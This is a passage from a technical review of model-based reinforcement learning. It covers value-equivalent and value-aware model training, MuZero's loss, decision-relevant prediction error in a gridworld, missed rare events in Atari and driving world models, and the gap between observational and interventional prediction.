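The sets of policies and functions describe what the model is for. Adding a policy or a function can only remove models from the acceptable class. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model remains, or no model at all if the agent cannot represent the true one. An agent with limited capacity therefore has a reason to keep the sets small.

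Some functions and policies can be added to the set used to judge a model without making the requirement stricter. A model that gives the correct average for each of two functions also gives the correct average for every weighted sum of them. A model that is right for the policies "always take action 1", "always take action 2" and so on is right for every policy, because any policy is a mixture of actions in each state. The set therefore needs only one policy per action.

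The paper also bounds how much freedom is left. For $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, and with the rewards known, the acceptable transition models form a set of dimension at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A|-mk\big).$$

A problem with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 state-action pairs with 10 probabilities each, so a model has 400 entries. Each set of 10 must sum to one, which leaves 360 free dimensions if there are no other restrictions. Each function fixes one average per pair, so three functions impose 120 equations. With 4 policies and these 3 functions, the formula gives at most $10\times(40-12)=280$ dimensions. With 10 functions, it gives 0, so only the true model is left.

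The formula starts from 400 instead of 360 because it omits the requirement that probabilities sum to one. If no combination of the three functions is constant, that requirement removes another 40 dimensions, leaving at most 240. In either case, many different models produce the same results for the chosen functions.

### When maximum likelihood picks the wrong model

Although many models can be acceptable, the 2020 paper proves that maximum likelihood may not find one, even when one is available. An example in its appendix has three states, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it arrives in state 1. From states 2 and 3, every action leads back to state 1, so the only real choice is between actions $a$ and $b$ in state 1. The agent's model can only give states 1 and 3 the same probability.

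| Chance of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3 | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum-likelihood model | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value-based model | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

Action $a$ earns more in the long run, about 0.71 per step against 0.63 for $b$, because it returns the agent to state 1 more often. The maximum-likelihood model matches the chance of reaching state 2 but underestimates the chance of staying in state 1, so a planner using it chooses $b$. The value-based model matches the chance of staying as closely as it can, and a planner using it chooses $a$.

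The value-based model gives zero probability to a move that happens 40% of the time under action $a$. Its log-likelihood, the usual measure of accuracy, is therefore minus infinity, the worst possible score. Giving the move zero probability is harmless because states 2 and 3 have the same value.

No model in the limited class is exactly value equivalent here, since none can give state 1 a probability above 0.5. The theorem describes the case where one is, as would happen if the true probabilities for $a$ were 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The value-based model would then give the correct probability of staying, while the maximum-likelihood model would give 0.25.

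### Experiments with limited models

The same paper compares the two training methods on three standard problems. In "four rooms", an agent crosses a grid of 68 cells to reach a goal, and one move in ten goes astray. In "catch", which has 250 states, it moves a paddle under a falling ball. In "cart-pole", it balances a pole on a moving cart. The researchers collected data with random actions, trained one transition model with each method, planned with each model, and ran the resulting policies in the real environment.

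They limited the models on purpose. For the first two problems, each model had to send every state through a small number of groups, each with a single distribution over next states. For cart-pole, they restricted the layers of a neural network in a similar way.

In four rooms and catch, the value-based models gave better policies in every setting, and the advantage was largest when the models were most limited. But these runs used the true value functions of randomly generated policies as $\mathcal{V}$, which a learning agent wouldn't have.

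Further runs used functions that the agent could represent. On catch, these functions only distinguished groups of states, and on cart-pole they were randomly generated neural networks. The value-based models still did better overall, in some cases by a wide margin. These results are good evidence that value-based training helps when a model can't fit everything, but they provide little evidence about models with ample capacity.

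### Proper value equivalence

Value equivalence does not specify which functions to include. Including all of them requires the model to reproduce every detail, even details that never affect a reward. At the depot, for example, one function equals 1 when the lamp is green and 0 otherwise, and only a model that predicts the lamp correctly can average it correctly.

*Proper Value Equivalence* solves this problem by asking the model to match the result of many Bellman updates instead of one. As the number of updates grows, the starting function stops mattering, and the condition becomes

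$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi,$$

where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the policy's value under the model. The designer no longer has to choose any functions, because each policy brings its own. The lamp function isn't the value function of any policy at the depot, so model B, which gets the lamp wrong, is properly value equivalent there.

Even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, many models can pass this test. The paper proves that all of them are good enough for planning, because a policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the environment. It's enough for the model to give the correct value for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. One of these policies is always optimal, and correct values rank them correctly.

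The paper describes a four-rooms model that gives every policy its correct value, even though the agent in it often moves diagonally, which the real environment does not allow. The errors in the model's transitions cancel out in the values.

The guarantee needs a very large set of policies. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, deterministic policies. Omitting even one can break the guarantee, because it may be the only optimal policy and the model may undervalue it. The guarantee also holds only for the reward function that defines the values, so model B loses it once the depot charges for wrong announcements.

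### MuZero's training objective

MuZero is the best-known system that trains its model on values. It does not predict observations, yet Wei and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier leading systems, including AlphaZero, in Go, chess and shogi.

Training uses recorded sequences of observations, actions and rewards. For each starting point $t$:

1. The encoder turns the observed situation into an internal state $z^0$.
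2. The model applies the next $K$ recorded actions, which produces internal states $z^1$ to $z^K$.
3. At each of these states, training compares the predicted reward and value with targets from the recording.

In the simplified form given in *Proper Value Equivalence*, the loss is

$$\ell(s_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\big(V_{t+k}-v(z^k)\big)^2+\big(r_{t+k}-\tilde r(z^k)\big)^2\Big].$$

The target $V_{t+k}$ is the discounted sum of the next $n$ recorded rewards, plus the discounted value estimate of the situation reached after them. The full system also trains its move predictions and outputs probabilities over ranges of values instead of single numbers.

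The paper proves that the squared error in proper value equivalence is at most a constant times the average of this loss, but only for the policy that collected the data. The proof requires that the value estimate's largest error is not too far above its average error. Under this condition, a low loss means the model is nearly right about the value of the agent's current behaviour.

The planning guarantee requires the right values for all deterministic policies, which MuZero's loss does not ensure. The planner searches for a policy better than the current one, but the bound doesn't cover the alternatives. Experiments are needed to determine how accurate the model's values are for unfamiliar policies.

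To narrow the gap, the researchers stored earlier versions of the policy with their value functions and trained the model to match those too. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, this gave a small but significant improvement in median score over their own MuZero baseline. They trained both versions on 500 million frames, compared with 20 billion in an earlier MuZero result, so it's unclear whether the advantage would persist with longer training.

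### Choosing the policies and functions in advance

A designer using value equivalence has to choose which policies and functions matter before the planner has found a good policy. In some cases, the agent's limits determine the choice. If the agent estimates values as a weighted sum of fixed features, a model that correctly predicts the average of each feature is as good for that agent as the true model. For example, an agent that only distinguishes clusters of states needs just the right probabilities of moving between clusters.

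A neural network has no such short list. The 2020 paper suggests sampling functions that the network could represent, as in the cart-pole experiment, but a sample can miss the function that matters. MuZero and Farahmand's iterative method instead use the current value estimate, which changes as the agent learns. These methods don't need a list in advance, but the model learns from estimates that may be wrong.

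### Learned values as training targets

Early in training, the value estimate is poor, so a model can match it closely and still be wrong about the true values. *Proper Value Equivalence* bounds the combined effect. Let $k$ be the number of updates made with the model and $n$ the number made with real data. The error with respect to the true value function is then at most

$$(\gamma^k+\gamma^n)\,\epsilon_v+\epsilon_{ve},$$

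where $\epsilon_v$ is the largest error in the value estimate and $\epsilon_{ve}$ is the mismatch between the two updates. With $\gamma=0.99$ and five updates of each kind, the factor in front of $\epsilon_v$ is 1.90, so the bound allows the error in the values to nearly double. With 100 updates of each kind, it's still 0.73.

A value estimate is also unreliable in states the agent has never visited. Training may therefore lead the model to predict an impossible state whose estimated value happens to be right. As soon as the estimate for that state changes, the values no longer match. Wei and colleagues describe this as a weakness of all value-aware losses, and say it gets worse when nothing keeps the model's predictions close to real states.

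*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses the problem by using the value function only near recorded states. It approximates the function by its slope at the recorded next state $s'$. For a predicted state $\hat s$, the loss then becomes a weighted squared error,

$$\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_i}(s')\Big)^2\,(\hat s_i-s'_i)^2,$$

where $i$ runs over the variables in the state. Errors in a variable count in proportion to the square of its slope. A variable that doesn't affect value has a slope of zero and drops out, while the others still have to be close to their recorded values.

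Wei and colleagues report that in two simulated control tasks, this loss remained stable even when the value estimates were still poor. With a large network, it produced a model much like one trained by maximum likelihood, but it led to better performance than maximum likelihood when the network was smaller or the state included irrelevant variables. As in the four-rooms and catch experiments, the benefit appeared when the model couldn't fit everything.

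### A failure in practice and its explanation

Continuous control, where actions are quantities such as joint torques, was the hardest test for value-aware losses. Lovatto et al. (2020), in *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods*, combined value-aware models with *actor-critic* methods, which train a policy and a value function together. Models trained by maximum likelihood often gave better results than the value-aware ones, with less computation. Lovatto et al. concluded that the theoretical guarantees of the value-aware approach did not ensure better performance on the task.

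In *$\lambda$-models*, Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) later traced much of this failure to the design of the models. The unsuccessful versions predicted the raw state, while MuZero uses a latent one. When the researchers gave Farahmand's iterative loss a latent model too, it performed about as well as MuZero's loss.

They also needed a second loss term, the latent prediction error, because the iterative loss diverged completely without it in their higher-dimensional experiments. This term measures predictive accuracy, so the successful version of value-aware training combined both standards.

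The 2023 study compared this combination with latent prediction alone on three simulated bodies trained to run. The value-aware losses gave a decisive improvement only on the humanoid, the hardest of the three, and did not worsen results on the other two. With smaller networks, MuZero's loss consistently did better on the two easier bodies, but no method did better than random actions on the humanoid.

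The same combination scales well. Wei and colleagues report that TD-MPC, a control method that trains its model on values, rewards and latent predictions, did substantially better than earlier leading methods on 104 control tasks. Because TD-MPC uses all three signals together, this result doesn't show how much the value term contributes.

### How random predictions bias the loss

A further problem appears when the model's predictions are random. In a random environment, a natural model samples one of the possible next states. Many value-aware losses compare the value of one sampled prediction with the value of one recorded outcome. On average, the squared difference is

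$$\big(\mathbb{E}V(\hat s)-\mathbb{E}V(s')\big)^2+\text{Var}\,V(s')+\text{Var}\,V(\hat s).$$

The first term is the error that training should reduce. The second comes from the environment and is the same for every model. The third comes from the model, so training can lower the loss by making predictions less varied, even if they become less correct.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, and never to a third state worth 4.

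| Model's prediction | Average value | Uncorrected loss | Loss minus the model's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 with equal chance (correct) | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| Always the state worth 4 | 4 | 26 | 26 |

The uncorrected loss is much lower for the wrong model. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that this can happen even with unlimited data and a class of models that includes the correct one. They correct the loss by drawing at least two predictions from the model, estimating the variance of the predictions' values, and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, the correct model then has the lowest loss.

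MuZero's loss also trains the value function, which creates an additional problem. Suppose the model is perfect and samples the state worth 10, but the recording continues from the state worth 0. Training then pulls the value of the good state towards 0. In other samples it pulls the value of the bad state towards 10, so both estimates drift towards 5. The average is still right, but a planner can no longer distinguish the two states. Subtracting the variance does not fully fix this, so the 2025 paper recommends the corrected loss for the model and a separate, standard method for the value function.

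A deterministic model, which always predicts a single next state, avoids both problems. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, even in a random environment, such a model can give the right average value one step ahead. If values change continuously from state to state, some state has exactly the average value, and the model can predict that one. The proof shows only that such a model exists, and finding it may be hard.

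The extra accuracy term can also make a deterministic model's values less accurate. It trains the model to predict the average of the possible latent vectors, and the value of that average vector generally differs from the average of the possible values. In the earlier example of a ball that lands at −1 or +1, suppose both landing points are worth 10 and the midpoint is worth 0. The average value is 10, but the value at the average position is 0. The two are guaranteed to match only if value is a linear function of the latent vector plus a constant.

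### Tests of the corrected losses

The two studies explain the bias differently. In 2023, Voelcker and colleagues attributed it to random environments. When they added noise to the humanoid's actions, MuZero's loss did no better than latent prediction alone at the highest noise level, while the iterative loss kept some of its advantage. The 2025 paper attributes the bias to random *models*, which doesn't fit the earlier result well because the 2023 experiments followed a design with deterministic models. The accuracy term may have contributed to that result, since it introduces its own bias in random environments, but it affected every method in the comparison.

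The 2025 experiments support the newer explanation. On 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, the corrected loss gave the lowest value error except in nearly deterministic environments. MuZero's uncorrected loss did badly even in those environments, because the models' initial predictions were very random.

Seven harder tasks used simulated humanoids and dogs. The correction clearly improved results with MuZero's loss on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. Stochastic models did better on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. Deterministic models trained with Farahmand's iterative loss did best on the humanoid tasks. Overall, the iterative loss performed as well as MuZero's or better, which reverses much of the negative verdict from 2020.

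Value-aware training is therefore workable in 2026, but it needs rewards and usually an accuracy term. Latent models such as LeWorldModel still train on latent prediction alone, without rewards. Estimating from data which errors matter is also still hard, as Wang, Fan and Huang found in their gridworld. Theory offers limited help, because the planning guarantee in *Proper Value Equivalence* applies only to models with exactly the right values, and the paper leaves models with approximately right values to future work.

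## Why equally accurate models can produce different plans

Average prediction error measures the size of a model's errors, but not where they occur. At the depot, errors about the bridge cost money, unlike errors about the lamp. Two models with the same average error can therefore lead to very different plans, even in the conditions they were trained for.

### Likelihood and reward across thousands of models

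Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gap between accuracy and reward on trained models. They gathered 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. All the models came from PETS, a method that trains neural networks to output probabilities and plans with them by repeated sampling. The researchers compared each model's log-likelihood on a dataset with the reward an agent earned by planning with that model, averaged over ten trials. They did this for three kinds of dataset:

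| Data used to measure likelihood | Correlation with reward, cart-pole | Correlation with reward, half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by an expert controller | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs by the learning agent | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

If more accurate models always led to higher reward, the correlations between accuracy and reward would be close to 1. On cart-pole, the correlation disappears when the data cover the whole state space, most of which a good controller never visits. Lambert and colleagues describe this as the general trend, but half-cheetah is an exception, with its weakest correlation on the expert runs. They connect this to early failures in some trials, from which the runner could not recover.

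The mismatch also appeared while a single model was training. On cart-pole, reward peaked and then fell while the likelihood on held-out data was still slowly improving. Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation likelihood would therefore have given a worse controller than choosing an earlier one.

The researchers also tried to make a model worse for planning without making it less accurate. They started with a cart-pole model; planning with it earned a reward of 176, where the maximum is about 180. They then searched for ways to lower the reward by changing only the model's last layer, which holds about 1% of the parameters, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood. Planning with the altered model earned 98, although its likelihood was slightly higher than before. The planned controls looked much the same as before except around step 25. Because the researchers searched for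 this model deliberately, the result shows that such models exist but not how often ordinary training produces them.

Lambert and colleagues also tried giving more weight to training data near an expert's trajectory. This raised the reward when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a near-optimal trajectory in advance. A model trained only on points very close to that trajectory did worse because the agent strayed from it. The link between likelihood and reward was slightly stronger when they measured likelihood on whole trajectories instead of randomly mixed steps.

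The models in this study differed in both the size and the location of their errors, so the correlations cannot separate the effects of the two.

### A gridworld with errors in chosen places

Wang and colleagues built models in which they could choose where the errors occurred. In their gridworld, an agent must pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps, and the best policy needs 11 to 13 steps. Six of the twelve numbers that describe the state matter for the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are a colour fixed for the whole episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two moving objects that the agent can ignore.

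Each of 48 models applies the true rules of the world and then adds random noise to the predicted state. One setting, $\sigma_R$, controls the noise on the six relevant variables, and another, $\sigma_I$, controls the noise on the six irrelevant ones. The noise builds up over a rollout. Another seven models are neural networks trained on recorded steps, for a total of 55 models.

The same planner used all of the models. In the main experiment, it tried all 256 sequences of four moves and scored each predicted end state by its exact optimal value. It looked this value up in a table after rounding the relevant variables to whole grid cells. It replanned after every move.

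*Decision-relevant error* is the squared error of a rollout, weighted by variable:

$$\text{DRPE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

Here $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the predicted value of variable $j$ after $t$ steps, $s_{t,j}$ is its true value under the same actions, and $H$ is 10. The weights $w_j$ add up to one and are zero for irrelevant variables. If all twelve variables have equal weight, the formula gives the total error. Wang and colleagues derived each variable's weight from how much a state's optimal value changes when that variable changes. This gave 0.29 for the agent's horizontal position and 0.10 for the door, but equal weights on the six relevant variables worked just as well.

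Some of the results for the 48 built models are:

| $\sigma_R$ | Total error with $\sigma_I=0$ | Total error with $\sigma_I=0.3$ | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.151 | 0.000 | 97% |
| 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.160 | 0.018 | 97% |
| 0.20 | 0.059 | 0.189 | 0.077 | 85% |
| 0.30 | 0.106 | 0.237 | 0.171 | 46% |
| 0.35 | 0.138 | 0.268 | 0.235 | 37% |

In the pair mentioned earlier, the model with a 97% success rate has $\sigma_R=0$, $\sigma_I=0.3$ and a total error of 0.151, while the model with a 37% success rate has $\sigma_R=0.35$, $\sigma_I=0.1$ and a total error of 0.152. Removing the irrelevant noise from the second model lowers its total error to 0.138, which makes it more accurate overall than the first, but does not raise its success rate.

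Across all 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error. A value of −1 would mean that every increase in error came with a drop in success. The researchers also compared 77 pairs of built models whose total errors were within 10% of each other. In these pairs, the gap in decision-relevant error had a correlation of 0.97 with the gap in success.

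### Three propositions

Wang and colleagues prove three results that explain this pattern. The first is that two models lead to the same actions and the same return if they agree on the relevant variables in every case the planner evaluates. The planner's scores depend only on those variables, so equal predictions give equal scores and the same first action. Both agents then reach states where the relevant variables have the same values, and the argument repeats at the next step.

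By the second proposition, total error puts almost no limit on how much the returns from two models can differ. The proof adds noise to the relevant variables of one model until the planner's choices no longer depend on the real state. It adds noise to the irrelevant variables of another model until the total errors match. By the first proposition, the second model still produces the best plans. The difference in return can be made arbitrarily close to the gap between the best policy and the best fixed sequence of actions.

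The third reason is that the planner rounds positions to whole cells, so an error of less than half a cell has no effect. With $\sigma_R=0.10$, four steps of accumulated noise push a coordinate into the wrong cell only about 1% of the time. With $\sigma_R=0.35$, this happens about 15% of the time after one step and 48% after four. As $\sigma_R$ increases, success therefore stays flat at first and then falls sharply.

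The same arithmetic explains the effect of planning depth. Wang and colleagues tested depths of one, two and four moves. Noise on relevant variables did more damage the further ahead the planner looked, but noise on irrelevant variables was harmless at every depth. The same model may therefore be good enough for planning one move ahead but not four.

Distance to the goal had a similar effect in the three versions of LeWorldModel compared in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*. For nearby goals, success rose from 78% to 84% to 94% as one-step error fell. For distant goals, the least accurate version did best. The other two tended to overshoot and on average finished further from the goal than an agent moving at random, though the cause may be their longer history input rather than their lower one-step error.

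### How much the correlations prove

The correlation of −0.84 comes mostly from how the researchers built the models. Within the 48 built models, the correlation between decision-relevant error and success reaches −0.98, but success there depends only on $\sigma_R$. For each value of $\sigma_R$, the six models with different irrelevant noise have the same success rate, as the first proposition requires. The 48 models therefore give the planner only eight different cases, and the correlation confirms that plans get worse as noise increases on the variables the planner uses. Wang and colleagues note that decisions depend on decision-relevant variables by definition.

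The low correlation for total error also depends on the experiment's design. Irrelevant noise alone raises total error from 0.020 to 1.864, while relevant noise alone raises it only to 0.138, so total error mostly reflects $\sigma_I$. Within any column of the table above, where $\sigma_I$ is fixed, total error ranks the models as well as decision-relevant error does. How unreliable total error is in practice therefore depends on how much trained models differ in their irrelevant errors, which we cannot learn from the built models.

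The seven neural networks are a better guide to trained models, and they give a different result:

| Training data and loss | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps, relevant variables only | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |
| 20,000 steps, more weight on relevant variables | 0.111 | 0.020 | 35% |
| 20,000 steps, more weight on key pickups and door openings | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
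| 20,000 steps, equal weights | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| 20,000 steps, less weight on relevant variables | 0.168 | 0.105 | 40% |
| 4,000 steps, equal weights | 0.187 | 0.125 | 47% |
| 12,000 steps, equal weights | 0.355 | 0.383 | 70% |

Both measures rank the seven networks in the same order, and each has a correlation of +0.43 with success. This means that networks with higher error tended to succeed more often, although seven networks are too few to support a firm conclusion. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error almost never reached the goal. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rollouts that drifted away from the training data after the loss stopped covering the irrelevant variables. The error scores missed the drift because they were calculated on recorded behaviour rather than on the actions the planner tried.

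The planner also had the advantage of an exact value table, which a real agent lacks. The planner looked up values by the relevant variables alone, so errors in irrelevant variables could not affect its choices. A learned value function may respond to the colour even when the colour has no effect on the task, and errors in the colour would then change the plan. Wang and colleagues suggest treating every variable the planner uses as relevant, which makes the list of relevant variables longer and specific to one planner.

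The decision-relevant error also depends on how each variable is scaled. The researchers scaled positions to between 0 and 1, so an error of one cell counts as 1/7, but they did not rescale the key and door flags. In the model with $\sigma_R=0.35$ and no irrelevant noise, those two flags account for 96% of the decision-relevant error when all six relevant variables have equal weight. This imbalance did not change the ranking of the built models, because their noise rises on all six variables together. It could change the ranking of trained models that predict positions well and flags badly, or the reverse.

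The gridworld shows that models with equal total error can differ by 60 points in success. There is some evidence of the same problem in larger trained models. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of latent models into a part shared by all candidate actions and a part that differs between them. In 6 of 16 combinations of model and task, correcting the smaller part improved the ranking of actions more than correcting the larger part.

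### Relevance depends on the task

The weights $w_j$ depend on the task, so a model's decision-relevant error can change while its predictions stay the same. This happens in the earlier example when the colour starts to determine which cell is the goal. The model with noise on the colour has a total error of 0.310, and the model with noise on the flipping bit has 0.333. Both have zero decision-relevant error in the original task. In the second task, the colour model's decision-relevant error rises to 0.214, while the other model's stays at zero. In that task, 35 of the colour model's 240 runs ended in the hazard and 8 ran out of time.

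The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows a tie in the first task and a gap in the second, not the reversal of rankings they describe. A reversal would need a third task in which the flipping bit matters and the colour doesn't. The first proposition implies that the colour model would then plan as well as a perfect model, while the other could fail.

### Rare events that decide the outcome

Averaging over time can hide an error just as averaging over variables can. Wang and colleagues trained another network on 12,000 steps of random movement, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. The network's average error was small for every variable, but when the agent reached the key, the network predicted 0.19 for the carrying flag, which should have been 1. The door opens only if the flag is above 0.5, so every plan that went through the door appeared to fail, and the agent wandered on the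 wrong side of the wall in every run.

Measuring decision-relevant error would not have revealed this. The network's average error on the carrying flag was 0.070, while a network trained on a mixture of random and expert steps had a higher average error, 0.080, and could still plan. Giving extra weight to key pickups and door openings cut the error on those events to a third. The network trained this way had the best success rate in the table, 79%, but the difference from 75% is within the margin of error.

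The pattern of errors over time also affects planning. Wang and colleagues made the noise in their built models persist from step to step while keeping its per-step size the same. With $\sigma_R=0.25$, the success rate was 67% with no persistence, 48% with moderate persistence and 74% with strong persistence. They suggest that frequent replanning partly corrects for a steady offset. Repeated errors were more harmful in the trained networks, where the agent went in circles until the researchers added random noise to the predictions during planning.

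Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, looked for decisive events in models that predict the frames of Atari games. Their test works as follows:

1. Start the model and the real game from the same point and run both for 60 steps with the same actions.
2. Use a separate program, trained to recognise rewards from pairs of frames, to compute the return from the model's frames.
3. Replace the model's frames with real ones around each real reward or game ending, and compute the return again.
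4. Do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen steps, for comparison.

The test gave reliable results for 44 combinations of model and game data. Replacing the frames around events removed a median of 70% of the error in the return, compared with 17% for replacing frames at random steps. For one model of the game Freeway, replacing fewer than 3 of the 60 steps removed 69% of the error.

These frames had a median pixel error 0.85 times that of other frames. When Liu and Tang instead replaced the frames with the largest pixel errors, they removed only 15% of the return error, slightly less than by replacing random steps. Pixel error was therefore a poor guide to which frames to improve first.

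Part of this result follows from the definitions, because a missed reward is always an error at a reward step. But a model can also predict rewards where there are none, and those errors fall at other steps. One model of the game Boxing predicted an average return of 6.67 when the true figure was 2.31, and replacing the event frames removed only 12% of the error. Errors at real events clearly dominated in 33 of the 44 cases, and errors elsewhere in 5. Most of the missed events were absent rather than late. On Freeway, for example, one model reproduced 9% of the rewards at the right step and only 15% within eight steps of it.

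Missed events also changed which plan looked best. Liu and Tang had models rank eight plans from each of 150 game states. In the first seven cases that passed their checks, giving the models real event frames cut the top-ranked plan's median regret, adjusted for the range of returns, from 0.565 to 0.141. This helps diagnose the errors, but an agent couldn't use it to plan because it doesn't have the real frames in advance.

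### Crashes missing from driving data

Driving datasets contain few accidents, and the dangerous situations in them nearly always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests what models learn from such data. For each of 100 recorded accidents, the researchers gave each model the path the car would follow and a camera image from half a second before the crash. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes. A new model trained on roughly equal amounts of accident and ordinary footage did so in 86%.

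The two existing models generated videos without the crash, in ways that are easy to miss when the footage looks realistic. Often the car slowed down or left its given path, or the vehicle ahead moved at the same speed so the gap never closed. On ordinary driving, the new model's video quality, measured by scores such as Fréchet video distance, was similar to or better than theirs, so those scores did not show which models would leave out a crash.

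The new model had an advantage in the crash test because its training clips came from the same collection as the test clips. A test with a real van and a pedestrian dummy avoided this problem. In six trials, the researchers asked each model to choose between braking and driving on at five moments before the dummy started to cross and five after. Once the dummy was crossing, the new model chose to brake every time and Vista 30% of the time. Before the crossing, Vista always correctly chose to drive on, while the new model braked too early in 3 of 30 cases. Thirty decisions from six trials are a small sample, but failing to brake for a pedestrian is a far worse mistake than braking early.

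### Using the measure when relevance is unknown

Wang and colleagues tried to estimate relevance from data, but did not succeed. They trained a value function on a learned model, changed one variable at a time, and recorded how much the estimated value moved. The resulting weights put about 40% of the total on irrelevant variables and had a correlation of only 0.09 with the true weights of the six relevant ones. Decision-relevant error computed with these weights had a correlation of −0.24 with success, the same as total error. They conclude that with sparse rewards, finding out which variables matter can be as hard as learning the model.

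A hand-made list of relevant variables may leave some out. Such omissions did no harm in the gridworld, where the carrying flag alone gave a correlation of −0.98, because the models were built with noise on all six relevant variables at once. But if a trained model failed to learn key pickups, a list without the carrying flag would not reveal the failure.

Adding an irrelevant variable, colour, to the list weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. A model that predicts the relevant variables perfectly but has $\sigma_I=0.6$ then scores 0.29, worse than the 0.20 of the model that succeeds only 37% of the time. A cautious designer who lists everything that might matter can therefore end up with a measure little better than total error.

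Another option is to weight predictions in training by how much they affect the planner's choices. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) did this in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* for a simulated car on a road where pedestrians sometimes step out. For each pedestrian, they gave the planner the model's prediction for that pedestrian and the recorded paths of everyone else. They compared the resulting controls with those for the fully recorded scene, repeated this with several sampled predictions, and used the largest difference as that pedestrian's weight. A person walking behind the car gets almost no weight, because predictions about that person barely change what the car does.

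In 100 simulated drives, the car had 1 collision with the weighted model and 11 with the same kind of model trained in the usual way. The average error in the pedestrians' predicted positions was almost the same, at 2.14 metres with weighting and 2.09 without. Weighting by the average difference in controls instead of the largest led to 7 collisions, so the weights need to reflect what a pedestrian might do. Training only on the difference in controls, without the likelihood, led to 14 collisions, more than with ordinary training.

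This method needs no list of relevant variables, but the weights are only as good as the planner that produces them. If the planner ignores cyclists, errors about cyclists get no weight, however dangerous they are. The experiment also covered only one type of scenario, and McAllister and colleagues call for tests in others.

A single weighted score is likely to mislead when neither a reliable list nor a trusted planner is available. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the error for each variable separately and checking decisive events, such as key pickups, individually. Someone still has to name those events, but listing a few is easier than weighting every variable in the state.

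## Predicting what happened versus what an action would cause

Weighting errors by relevance doesn't help if a model has learned the wrong link between actions and outcomes. A training log contains only the outcomes of the actions that someone chose, often for reasons the log doesn't record. A planner needs predictions of what would happen if it selected an action itself.

### Observing an action and setting it

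Suppose a human driver made the logged trips at the depot, always with light loads. Ice forms on the bridge on 20% of days, and an icy bridge fails. The driver can see the ice and takes the detour on those days. The log contains the route and pay for every trip but nothing about ice. As before, the pay is 10 if the bridge holds, −100 if it fails and 6 for the detour.

| Prediction | Mean pay, bridge | Mean pay, detour |
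|---|---|---|
| $P(\text{future}\mid\text{history})$ | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| $P(\text{future}\mid\text{history},\text{action})$ | 10 | 6 |
| $P(\text{future}\mid\text{history},do(\text{action}))$ | −12 | 6 |

The top row leaves out the route, so its prediction is an average weighted by how often the driver takes each one: $0.8\times10+0.2\times6=9.2$. This prediction is the same for both routes, so it cannot rank them. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) finds that models which predict the next state from the current state alone learn this kind of average and generally cannot recover what other actions would do.

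The middle row includes the route the driver took. Every logged bridge trip earned 10, so a model that perfectly fits the log predicts 10 for the bridge. The bottom row shows what a robot would earn on average if it could not see the ice and took the bridge every day, which is $0.8\times10+0.2\times(-100)=-12$.

A planner needs the values in the bottom row. If it uses the middle row, the robot always takes the bridge and loses 12 per trip, when it could have earned 6 by taking the detour. Testing the model on more trips from the same log would not reveal the error, because the driver earned 10 on every bridge trip.

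*Counterfactual* questions differ because they arise after the outcome is known. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle drifting in a hidden current. Suppose the model expects one heading to lead to position 10 and another to lead to position 4. The vehicle takes the first heading and ends up at 13, so the current added 3. The best estimate of where the other heading would have led that day is therefore 4 + 3 = 7. A planner choosing a heading in advance cannot make this correction because it hasn't yet observed the drift. Many papers on world models nevertheless use "counterfactual" for any question about an action the agent did not take.

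### When logs are enough

Yu and colleagues give two conditions under which a log can answer a planner's question. There must be no hidden common cause of the action and the outcome, and the log must cover every relevant action. Under these conditions,

$$P(\text{future}\mid h,do(a))=P(\text{future}\mid h,a),$$

where $h$ is the recorded history, so ordinary training on the log aims at the right target. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) puts the first condition another way: the logged action must carry no information about the world beyond what is already in the history. The driver's choice of route breaks this condition because it reveals whether there was ice.

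Recording ice in the log would remove the hidden cause but expose a gap in coverage. The log has no bridge trips on icy days, so the model's prediction for those trips would be a guess. The driver could have avoided both problems by flipping a coin to choose each route, though some bridges would have collapsed. A fifth of the bridge trips would then have fallen on icy days, and the average pay for all bridge trips would have approached −12 even if nobody recorded the ice.

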